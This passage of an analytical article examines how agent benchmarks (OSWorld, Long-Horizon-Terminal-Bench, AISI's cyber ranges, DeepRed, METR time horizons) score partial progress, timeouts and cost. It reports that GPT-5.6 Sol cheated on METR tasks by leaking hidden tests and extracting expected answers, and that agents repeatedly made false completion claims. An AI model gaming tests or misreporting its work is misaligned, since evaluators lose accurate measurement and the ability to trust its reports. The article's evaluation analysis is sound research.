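The partial scores suggest that the true figure is much nearer to 4% than to 79%. At a steady pace, an agent that has earned 0.35 after 90 minutes would need more than four hours in total to earn full credit, and one that has earned 0.10 would need 15 hours. Progress is rarely steady, though, and an agent can also time out because it is going in circles. Li and colleagues conclude that agents often string together many correct actions but can't turn them into a finished result in time. The time-outs are consistent with this conclusion, but counting them doesn't show whether an agent was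 slow or stuck, and the time limit also includes time spent waiting for the model's servers.

Only 14 of the 124 agents that stopped by themselves were close to success, with scores of 0.75 or more. The paper calls these runs false finishes. Seven models stopped on the legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. They probably believed they had finished, and a more careful final check might have rescued their runs. Kimi K2.6, by contrast, averaged only 0.11 on the runs it ended itself, which looks more like giving up than mistakenly believing the work was complete.

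The scaffold also affects whether an early stop is final. A scaffold that sent an agent back to work after a wrong submission, as AISI's did, would let the agent use the remaining time in these runs.

### Moving the pass mark

The 0.95 rule converts partial scores to pass or fail, and the results depend heavily on the threshold. Requiring a perfect score cuts the number of passes from 50 to 25, because half of the passing runs left something undone or slightly wrong. The average pass rate falls from 6.4% to 3.2%, and Grok 4.5's falls from 28.3% to 19.6%.

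The 0.95 pass mark is stricter on tasks with fewer subtasks, whether or not those tasks matter more. If all subtasks are all-or-nothing and have equal weight, an agent that misses one of ten subtasks fails with 0.90, while one that misses one of twenty passes with 0.95. On the same assumptions, an agent could get three of the legal task's 70 stages wrong and still pass with 0.957.

The pass mark also affects the ranking. At 0.95, eleven of the 17 models passed at least two tasks. At 1.0, a perfect score, only seven passed any, so ten tied at zero. Those ten include at least four of the eleven, along with Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, which passed nothing at either mark. Lowering the mark to 0.90 would break the tie between Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 at 0.95, since Kimi K2.6's run that scored 0.94 would then count as a pass.

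Ranking by mean R requires no pass mark, but it gives a different order. The rank correlation between mean R and the pass rate at 0.95 was 0.74. The pass rate at or near 1.0 matters to someone who needs finished work, because a mean of 0.5 may come from many half-finished tasks that a person would have to complete. The mean is more useful to a developer comparing two early versions of a model that both pass almost nothing.

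### Three hours with a check every thirty minutes

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) doubled the time limit to three hours and scored the container's state every 30 minutes. Unlike OSWorld 2.0's final scores, these checks show what a shorter run would have earned, if the agent would have worked the same way under a shorter limit.

The new version keeps the original 46 tasks, with some defects repaired, and adds 31 more. In 30 of the new tasks, the agent has to rebuild a piece of scientific or engineering software from six examples of its behaviour, and the scoring program tests the result on three others. The team tested 15 models in 1,145 scored runs, of which 192 (16.8%) passed at the 0.95 threshold. GPT-6 Astra passed 37 of the 77 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32. Sol had passed 7 of 46 in July, but the tasks changed along with the time limit, so the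 difference doesn't measure the effect of the extra time.

The timing of the passes within the October runs is better evidence.

| Hour of the run | Share of solved tasks | Share of spending | Approximate pass rate if runs had ended then |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 18% | 10% |
| Second | 21% | 31% | 13% |
| Third | 21% | 51% | 17% |

The last column multiplies the shares by the final pass rate of 16.8%. The third hour added as many solved tasks as the second, so the success curve was still rising when time ran out. A limit of 90 minutes, as in July, would have missed between a fifth and two fifths of the successes.

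The mean partial-credit score across 693 runs also rose, from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end. After the first 30 minutes, 267 runs gained more than 0.05 and 60 crossed the pass mark for the first time. After the first hour, 181 runs still gained more than 0.05 and 38 went on to pass.

In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes, so a larger time budget lowered the score. Of these runs, 54 continued until the time limit. Most of the drops were in games and puzzles, where a bad move can ruin a good position. A rule that keeps the highest score so far, as AgentBoard's does, would have hidden these drops.

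For every model, the mean score of its failed runs was also higher at three hours than at one hour. The team takes this as evidence that many failed runs were unfinished rather than stuck. The increase does show that agents were still earning credit, but not that they were on course to pass. An agent can spend hours completing the remaining easy subtasks without getting any closer to solving the one that blocks it.

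The new tasks raise the same doubt about easy credit. On the 30 reconstruction tasks, the average score was 0.221 with binary scoring and 0.653 with partial credit. If a pass earns full credit, the failed runs must have averaged about 0.55. Li and colleagues conclude that binary scoring ignores a lot of progress. But the lower levels of their scoring scheme may be easy to reach, in which case a score of 0.55 would be weak evidence of how close an agent was to passing.

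Early claims of success remained common, but they no longer ended the run. MiniMax M3 claimed to have finished an average of 58 times on each task it never solved. Of all completion claims, 92% came from runs that never passed, but that percentage exaggerates how often agents misjudge their work, since one agent can make dozens of claims. Letting runs continue after a claim changes which ones can gain from more time. An agent that stopped too early in July had ended its run, whereas in October it could keep working, and at least 800 of the 953 failed runs used the full three hours.

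A success in the third hour cost about $708 in total spending, compared with $90 in the first hour, because every step sends the model a longer history. These estimates ignore the discounts that providers give for repeated text, so the real gap is probably smaller. GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $397 per task and passed five more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about $68 per task. Between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went to tasks it didn't solve.

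Under the 0.95 rule, Kimi K3 was one of the models that no other model beat on both cost and pass rate. Under the stricter rule, at least one model beat it on both, because several of its passes scored just below the stricter mark.

### Whether graded scores rank models better

Li and colleagues argue that partial credit is necessary to rank models on tasks this hard. Their main example is the group of models that each passed one task in July, whose mean scores range from 0.27 to 0.32. But each model attempted each task only once. If the difference between two models' scores on a task has a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the average difference over 46 tasks is 0.25/√46, or about 0.037. Two equally good models would then differ by 0.05 or more about one time in six. Partial credit breaks ties, but the resulting order may not reflect real differences between the models.

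In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (November 2026), Dong, Zhan and Hu used published runs from eight benchmarks to sort the top agents into tiers. A new tier begins only when an agent is significantly worse than the leader of the tier above. The top ten agents formed a single tier on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and two tiers on OSWorld-Verified. Errors in the tests make the rankings even less reliable. A stricter set of tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted SWE-bench solutions, while neighbouring agents were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

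For five of the benchmarks, the runs also produced a measured quantity, such as a contest score or a program's speed. Each task has a reference, such as the median human contestant's result or an expert's. Dong and colleagues scored these runs in three ways and counted the tiers among the top ten models (or all seven on SWE-fficiency). The "pass/fail" score was the benchmark's own verdict where it had one, and otherwise recorded whether the run reached the reference.

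| Benchmark | Runs better than the reference | Tiers, pass/fail | Tiers, partial credit up to the reference | Tiers, credit beyond the reference too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | Not available |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

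Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench gives partial credit only up to the reference. This kind of credit added a tier on one benchmark, removed one on another and changed nothing on the other three. Credit beyond the reference helped on ALE-Bench and AlgoTune, where many runs had already passed it. Credit below the reference can't separate agents that already reach it, and credit above it adds little when few agents get that far.

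A test on ALE-Bench also suggests that partial credit can help separate weak models. Dong and colleagues divided 141 models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later, though some of the release dates are estimates. When a pass required beating the contest winner, 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every task, and the top ten among them formed one tier. Partial credit up to the median human split that top ten into two tiers, but it put the top ten later models into a single tier because they were too strong for it to separate. The strict pass rule on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench similarly left most models at zero in July, which makes the claim for partial credit plausible there, although Dong and colleagues didn't test that benchmark.

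### The clipped log-ratio score

To give credit on both sides of the reference, Dong and colleagues propose

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base))).

Here J is the measured quantity, such as a program's running time, J_base is a weak baseline and J_ref is a strong reference. G is 1 if the result is valid and 0 if it isn't, so a fast program that gives wrong answers scores 0. A valid result scores 0 if it equals the baseline and 1 if it equals the reference. The minimum and maximum keep the score between 0 and 3.

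Suppose a database query takes 100 seconds at first and the reference solution takes 25.

| Agent's running time | Pass/fail at the reference | Credit up to the reference | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 seconds | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 25 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12.5 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 second | 1 | 1 | 3 (3.3 before the clip) |

The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score shouldn't depend on whether the evaluator measures in seconds or minutes, so it can use only the ratio x = J / J_base. Credit should also add up when improvements multiply, so halving the time twice should earn twice as much as halving it once. This gives f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), and the only continuous functions that satisfy it are multiples of the logarithm. The clip at 3 is a convention. Without it, a task whose reference barely beats the baseline can dominate the total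 score, because the formula divides by a number close to zero. On SWE-fficiency, one task with an expert speed-up of 1.001 would have made up a third of the total.

This score treats cut-off runs differently than a checklist of subtasks does. An agent that runs out of budget after writing a working query that takes 50 seconds keeps its 0.5. If its query doesn't work at that point, it gets 0, however close it was to a valid result. The method therefore doesn't help with tasks like the legal one, where an agent may have done most of the work without producing anything that can be measured on a single scale.

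Such scales are rare in general benchmarks. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and they found none in samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and a third benchmark. They reran 13 of the 18 with four models, three times each, changing the tests only so that they printed the measured quantity. On a task about optimising an investment portfolio, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every time, but the median speed-up was 10.9 for Opus 5 and 1.3 for the other two.

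The differences between models across all 13 tasks were much less clear. Pass/fail scores separated three of the six pairs of models, and the measured quantities separated four. The additional pair, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, was no longer distinguishable among passing runs alone.

When models' scores are close together, benchmark designers more often write harder tasks. Terminal-Bench reports that the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points on version 2.1 to 12.7 on version 3.0. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra stayed as close as before, 0.5 points apart on the old version and 0.3 on the new one. Both of their scores fell from almost 80% to about 21%, which leaves much more unfinished work for a partial-credit score to measure.

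## Counting completed steps in a simulated network attack

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench averages its scores over dozens of unrelated tasks, whereas The Last Ones, the simulated company network from AISI's token experiments, is a single task of 32 steps. No model had completed it before April 2026, so AISI reported the average number of steps agents completed. This score recorded progress that a completion rate would have missed, but two agents with the same average can differ greatly in what they can do.

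### The range and its score

The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated network built for attack exercises. It has about 20 computers on four subnetworks, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The agent starts with access to the network but no login credentials, and it succeeds if it extracts data from a protected database. AISI divided this attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, into 32 steps grouped into nine milestones.

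McFadyen and colleagues credit an agent as soon as it reaches a milestone, and the agent keeps that credit whatever it does afterwards, as in AgentBoard. During the run, the agent learns only whether it has completed the whole attack, so it can't use its step count as guidance.

The range is easier to attack than most company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that it has no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. An agent that would set off an alarm at every step therefore gets the same score as one that completes the same steps without setting off any.

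### Results

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. NIST, the US government's standards agency, later reported results for Kimi K3, whose weights anybody can download. Each of the three models below had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. The last column shows the average without the complete runs, which count as 32 steps each.

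| Model | Average steps, all runs | Complete attacks | Average steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 of 10 | 17.7 |

Mythos Preview completed an average of six more steps than Opus 4.6, but in its failed runs it averaged less than two more. Most of the gap comes from the three runs in which it completed the whole attack.

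A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, compared with 2 of 10 in an earlier report.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a completion rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 65%. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of three or more completions would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint probably was better, since it also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost cap of about $80 per run for AISI's original runs on The Last Ones. Fifty runs would therefore cost at most about $4,000, which seems modest for a result that informs government policy.

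### What the token cap does to the count

No model that AISI tested could complete the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a cap of 10 million would have given every model a completion rate of zero, including the one that later finished six runs in ten. The average number of completed steps avoids this problem because agents earn credit for early steps long before they use 30 million tokens. But an average at 10 million tokens is evidence only about the part of the attack that agents can reach with that budget.

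AISI's chart of average steps against tokens also mixes different sets of runs. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had ten runs each, all capped at 10 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens, but only five of them continued up to 100 million. If the 15 runs average 8 steps at 10 million tokens and the five that continue average 10, the line jumps by two steps at that point, even though no agent has completed another step. AISI marks this point with a dashed line.

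Three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on the range were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two, Sonnet 4.5 (the oldest) and the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview (the newest), had plateaued. The study's plateau rule counts even one extra step in one of five runs (0.6 percentage points) during the last doubling of tokens as continued growth, so no run of either model can have gained a step between 50 and 100 million tokens.

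Those curves are flat for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 apparently got stuck early. Many of Mythos Preview's runs had already completed every step, while the others were stuck somewhere along the way. An average can't rise much once most runs are complete, so a flat line near the top doesn't show that the unfinished runs couldn't get further with more tokens. AISI had found that the April checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens.

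### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agent A reaches step 16 in all ten of its runs. Agent B completes all 32 steps of the attack in four runs and gets stuck after step 5 in the other six, so its average is (4 × 32 + 6 × 5) / 10 = 15.8 steps.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 16 | 15.8 |
| Median steps | 16 | 5 |
| Complete attacks | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Score if half the credit depends on completion | 0.25 | 0.45 |

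The agents complete almost the same number of steps on average, and A's median is three times B's, but only B ever gets the data. With three attempts, B would have a 78% chance of completing the attack at least once (1 − 0.6³). On a real network, a failed first attempt might alert the defenders, in which case B's 40% chance of success on a single attempt would matter more.

The average is insensitive to completion because of how it adds up. If the steps come in a fixed order, then

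average steps = q₁ + q₂ + … + q₃₂,

where qₖ is the share of runs that completed at least k steps. For A, the first sixteen terms are 1 and the rest are 0. For B, the first five are 1 and the other 27 are 0.4. The completion rate is q₃₂, just one of the 32 terms. If A's runs had all ended at step 31, its average would be 31 and its completion rate would still be zero.

These terms also show where the agents fail. A always stops at the same place, which suggests an obstacle at step 17 that it can't get past. More attempts probably wouldn't help, but a slightly better model, or A with a person's help on that one step, might get much further. B can complete every step, but not reliably, and most of its failures come early. Publishing all 32 shares would let readers see both patterns. AISI's charts include a band from the worst run to the best. That band would distinguish A from B, but it would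 look the same whether B had finished one run or nine.

Press reports can easily lead readers to mistake the average for a typical run. The Decoder wrote that Kimi K3 "gets halfway" through the attack, which fairly describes its average of 17 steps out of 32. But one of its ten runs completed the whole attack, and NIST concluded from that run that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help.

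### Hard steps and harmful steps

An average of 16 steps out of 32 means half the work only if the steps are equally hard. We can roughly test this with the published results. If an agent has the same chance p of getting through each step, and a run ends at the first failure, then the share of runs that complete at least k steps is pᵏ, and the average number of steps is p + p² + … + p³². For each model, we can choose the p that matches its average, then calculate how often it would complete all 32 steps under these assumptions.

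Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which implies a completion rate of about 22%, but it finished none of its ten runs. Kimi K3 averaged 17, which implies 25%, and finished one run in ten. Mythos Preview averaged 22, which implies 46%, and finished three in ten. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but the rate estimated from the average was higher than the actual rate for all three models, so they probably failed more often in the later steps.

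The later steps may be harder. The token cap could also produce this pattern, because a run is much more likely to reach the 100-million-token limit at step 25 than at step 5. A table of stop reasons like the one for Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench would help distinguish between these explanations.

Because the steps come in order, the score doesn't show whether an agent could do the steps after the one where it gets stuck. An agent that can't do step 17 scores 16, even if it could do the last 15 steps perfectly. This happened in AISI's tests on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The April checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck in a part of the range made up of ordinary office computing, so AISI noted that its failure was not necessarily evidence of weakness against industrial systems. Starting some runs from a later step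 would test the later part separately.

Harm varies between steps even more than difficulty does. In The Last Ones, the attacker's goal is the database, and an agent that stops at step 16 hasn't reached it. If each step earns 1/32 of the credit, stealing the data counts as much as the first look around the network. The completion rate therefore matters most to an evaluator concerned with autonomous attacks. But a half-finished attack can still do harm, since the agent may already have stolen credentials that a person could use. If the concern is skilled criminals who use agents as assistants, agent A, which reliably does the first half of the work, may be more dangerous than agent B.

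### The case for counting steps

Until April 2026, a completion rate would have provided almost no information. AISI's chart from that month covers nine models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, and eight had never finished the attack. A government that tracked only completions would have seen zero for every model, then 3 runs in 10, then 6 in 10 a month later. The step counts showed that Opus 4.6, released in February, was already getting halfway on average. They also showed that agents got further with more tokens, which was a reason to expect that a model would eventually finish.

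Zero completions in ten runs are also weak evidence that a model can't complete the attack. A model with a 10% chance of completing each run would fail all ten about 35% of the time. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 could therefore have the same true completion rate, and their average step counts are consistent with that, since they differ by only one step.

These arguments support publishing step counts next to completion rates, but a step count doesn't predict when a model will complete the whole attack. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps didn't show whether completion was two months or two years away. Step counts also become less useful as models improve. NIST reports 28.5 steps for the most capable US models, which leaves little room to tell a stronger model from a weaker one.

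### DeepRed: checkpoints from public write-ups

AISI built the attack route into The Last Ones, so it knew which steps to count. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) took their steps from solutions that hobbyists publish after solving hacking puzzles. Their benchmark, DeepRed, consists of ten of these puzzles, known as capture-the-flag challenges, of low to moderate difficulty. In each one, the agent works from one virtual machine (a simulated computer) and attacks another. The team turned each public solution into a sequence of pass-or-fail checkpoints, and an agent's score is the share it passes.

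Ten models attempted every challenge three times, with a limit of 60 steps, where a step is one action by the agent rather than a stage of the attack. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, passing 35% of the checkpoints on average. Four other models passed between 20% and 22%, and the weakest passed 5%. In preliminary tests, no agent had captured the final flag of any of the ten challenges, so a binary score would probably have been close to zero for every model. Partial credit clearly separated the best model from the rest and the weakest from the middle, but not the four models at 20% to 22%, whose ranges across runs overlap.

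Al-Kaswan and colleagues also used partial credit to find where agents struggled. Agents did better on challenges that follow a common pattern and worse on those that require unusual discoveries. They made most of their progress in the first 20 steps. After that, they tended to repeat commands that had already failed or start over.

The experiment never tested a larger budget, though these results seem to suggest that one wouldn't have helped much. MiniMax-M1 averaged 59.9 steps with a limit of 60, so at least 26 of its 30 runs must have reached the limit. Al-Kaswan and colleagues argue that success depends more on the quality of interaction than on the amount, because models that used more tokens often did worse. This compares different models, so it is weak evidence of what the same model would do with 600 steps. On The Last Ones, the strongest models kept making progress for tens of millions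 of tokens, though they were newer and more capable than those in DeepRed.

### Whether a model can do the counting

On DeepRed, one language model summarises the log of a run, and another reads the summary and decides which checkpoints the agent passed. To test this method, four people labelled 60 runs, with two of them reading each run. Early on, a single run took them several hours.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict:

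κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The human raters agreed with one another with a kappa of 0.78. The best pair of models, Gemini 3 Flash for the summaries and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the judgements, agreed with the human raters with a kappa of 0.72. If raters pass a fifth of all checkpoints, they would agree on 68% of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.72 means they agree on about 91%.

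The remaining 9% is large compared with the gaps between most models. Errors that go equally in both directions cancel out in the average score, but if the judge consistently overrates agents that describe their work confidently, their scores rise by several points. The 0.72 may also be slightly too high, because the team picked the best of twelve combinations using the same 60 runs from which it calculated that figure.

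The choice of summarizer affects agreement with people more than the choice of judge does. With summaries from Grok 4.1 Fast, every judge had a negative kappa, meaning it agreed with people less often than chance would predict. With summaries from Gemini 3 Flash, three of the four judges had a kappa between 0.62 and 0.72. A judge can't give credit for evidence that the summary leaves out, so anyone who reuses this method should test the summaries first.

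### Routes that nobody listed

DeepRed assumes that each challenge has a single route to the flag. Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge that a write-up may leave out steps or describe only one of several possible solutions. They saw no alternative routes in the runs they checked by hand. For challenges with several routes, they recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each. The assumption is safer for weak agents than for strong ones, because an agent that rarely gets past the first steps has little chance to find an unexpected route.

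AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has no planted route, and its defences are stronger than those of The Last Ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run stopped because of an infrastructure fault, and counting it as a failure would lower that model's success rate to 92%.

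According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router also let the agents reach protected internal systems from the start, which AISI had not intended. An agent that benefits from such a mistake can skip steps the designers expected it to need, and a fixed checklist would mark those steps as missed.

Without a planted route, AISI had no list of 32 steps to compare the runs with. It could still count broad stages, such as gaining control of each of the network's three divisions, because those don't depend on the route. The pass-or-fail result doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol came close or never got started, and it wouldn't show how far cut-off runs had got either. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a cap of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its runs before they succeeded, and a pass-or-fail score would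 have rated them the same as Sol's.

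## What METR's time horizons say about longer runs

The Last Ones and Zero Energy are each a single long attack, whereas METR tests agents on hundreds of tasks of different lengths. It reports a time horizon, like the one AISI calculated for its cyber tasks, but mainly at a 50% probability of success. Forecasters use the trend in this number to predict when agents will complete much longer tasks. Those predictions depend on how METR scores runs that hit a limit or break the rules, and on why agents fail more often as tasks get longer.

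### From human times to a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page it updates with new results. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

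The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln[S / (1 − S)] = a − b × log₂ t,

where t is the human time and S is the probability that the agent completes the task. The left side is the log-odds of success, which fall by b each time t doubles. Rearranging gives

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β = b / ln 2 determines how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). With h = 4 hours and β = 0.8, it is 42 minutes.

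METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a four-hour horizon may never have had a run that lasted four hours.

The human times are least certain for the longest tasks. In January 2026 METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), with 228 tasks. People would need eight hours or more for 31 of them, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 came out at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, mostly because the tasks had changed or because of random variation between runs. (METR corrected an error in its analysis in March, so these January figures are slightly out of date.)

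METR also averages only the successful human attempts, which makes the human times too short, as dropping people's unfinished sessions would. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, however, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone doing similar work in their own job. In the same reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the variation between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon.

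### Runs that reach the limit

Each of METR's runs has a token limit and a time limit. METR's page doesn't list either limit or explain how METR scores a run that reaches one. Every run enters the fit as a success or a failure, so a cut-off run presumably counts as a failure unless the agent has already produced a passing result. After the runs, METR checks whether the model had a large enough token budget, but the page gives no criterion for "enough".

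The limits could matter a lot, because small changes in success rates cause large changes in the horizon. Suppose an agent succeeds in 25% of its runs on eight-hour tasks, and the limit cuts off another 25%. If none of the cut-off runs would have succeeded, a curve with β = 0.8 through that point has a horizon of 2 hours. If all of them would have succeeded, the horizon is 8 hours. On AISI's cyber tasks, a larger token cap raised the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

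METR published a new measurement on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. One new task was to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

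*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The figure is third-hand, so it deserves less weight than METR's own numbers. AISI's power law implies that tasks of that length need tens of millions of tokens, so token budgets would matter a great deal.

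### Three horizons for one model

A run's outcome can also be disputed when the agent finishes in time. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

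METR calculated Sol's 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR's standard rule measures what Sol achieves without cheating. It probably understates what Sol could achieve, since Sol might have succeeded honestly in some of the runs where it cheated. Counting cheating as success treats every exploit as evidence of skill at the task.

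Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The 71-hour estimate therefore depends more on the remaining tasks, as in the earlier example where discarding cut-off runs left mostly easy ones. The estimate's interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

A larger budget would show how a cut-off run ends, but not what Sol would have done without cheating. To learn that, METR would have to fix the environments or change the instructions, then rerun the tasks. METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

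METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, relying mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and little on the time horizon.

### A constant chance of failure

Even a well-measured horizon is only one point on the curve of success rate against task length. To predict success on much longer tasks, a forecaster also needs to know the curve's shape, which depends on how agents fail.

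Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possibility, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. The chance of failing at the next moment, for an agent that hasn't failed yet, is its hazard rate. A constant hazard rate produces exponential decay, as in radioactive atoms, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

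S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks, because it would have to get through both days without failing. The model also predicts how horizons at different success rates relate to one another:

(horizon at success rate p) / (horizon at success rate q) = ln p / ln q.

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32), because an agent with an 80% chance of getting through each of three equal stretches has a 51% chance of getting through all three. The 99% horizon would be a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or about three and a half minutes for an agent whose 50% horizon is four hours.

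Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data. His curves fitted some AI models better than METR's did and others worse, but he didn't run a formal comparison.

The prediction looks less accurate for newer models. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted the logistic curve to METR's public data and reported 15 fits for the strongest models. In these fits, the 80% horizon is between 10% and 29% of the 50% horizon, compared with about a third under Ord's rule. Claude Opus 4.6 had a fitted 50% horizon of 664 minutes. Ord's rule gives it an 80% horizon of 214 minutes, but the fitted curve gives 68 minutes.

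People didn't match the constant-hazard model either. They completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so with a constant hazard they would complete 0.4% of 12-hour tasks (eight half-lives). In METR's data, they completed more than 20%. Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, which understates the gap. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data may combine people of different ability.

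### Fits with a falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's results:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where s sets the time scale and κ sets how the hazard changes. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and if κ is above 1, it rises. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest and about 0.37 for people. He took this to mean that an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail.

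Ord changed his mind in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. His main reason was that κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours.

| Human time | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.8 |
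|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% | 82% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 75% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 14% |

The Weibull curve and METR's curve are almost the same up to four hours, but at 40 hours METR's curve predicts more than twice the success rate. The existing data aren't enough to tell which is right. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for seven others. The curves also differ on very short tasks. Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of METR's.

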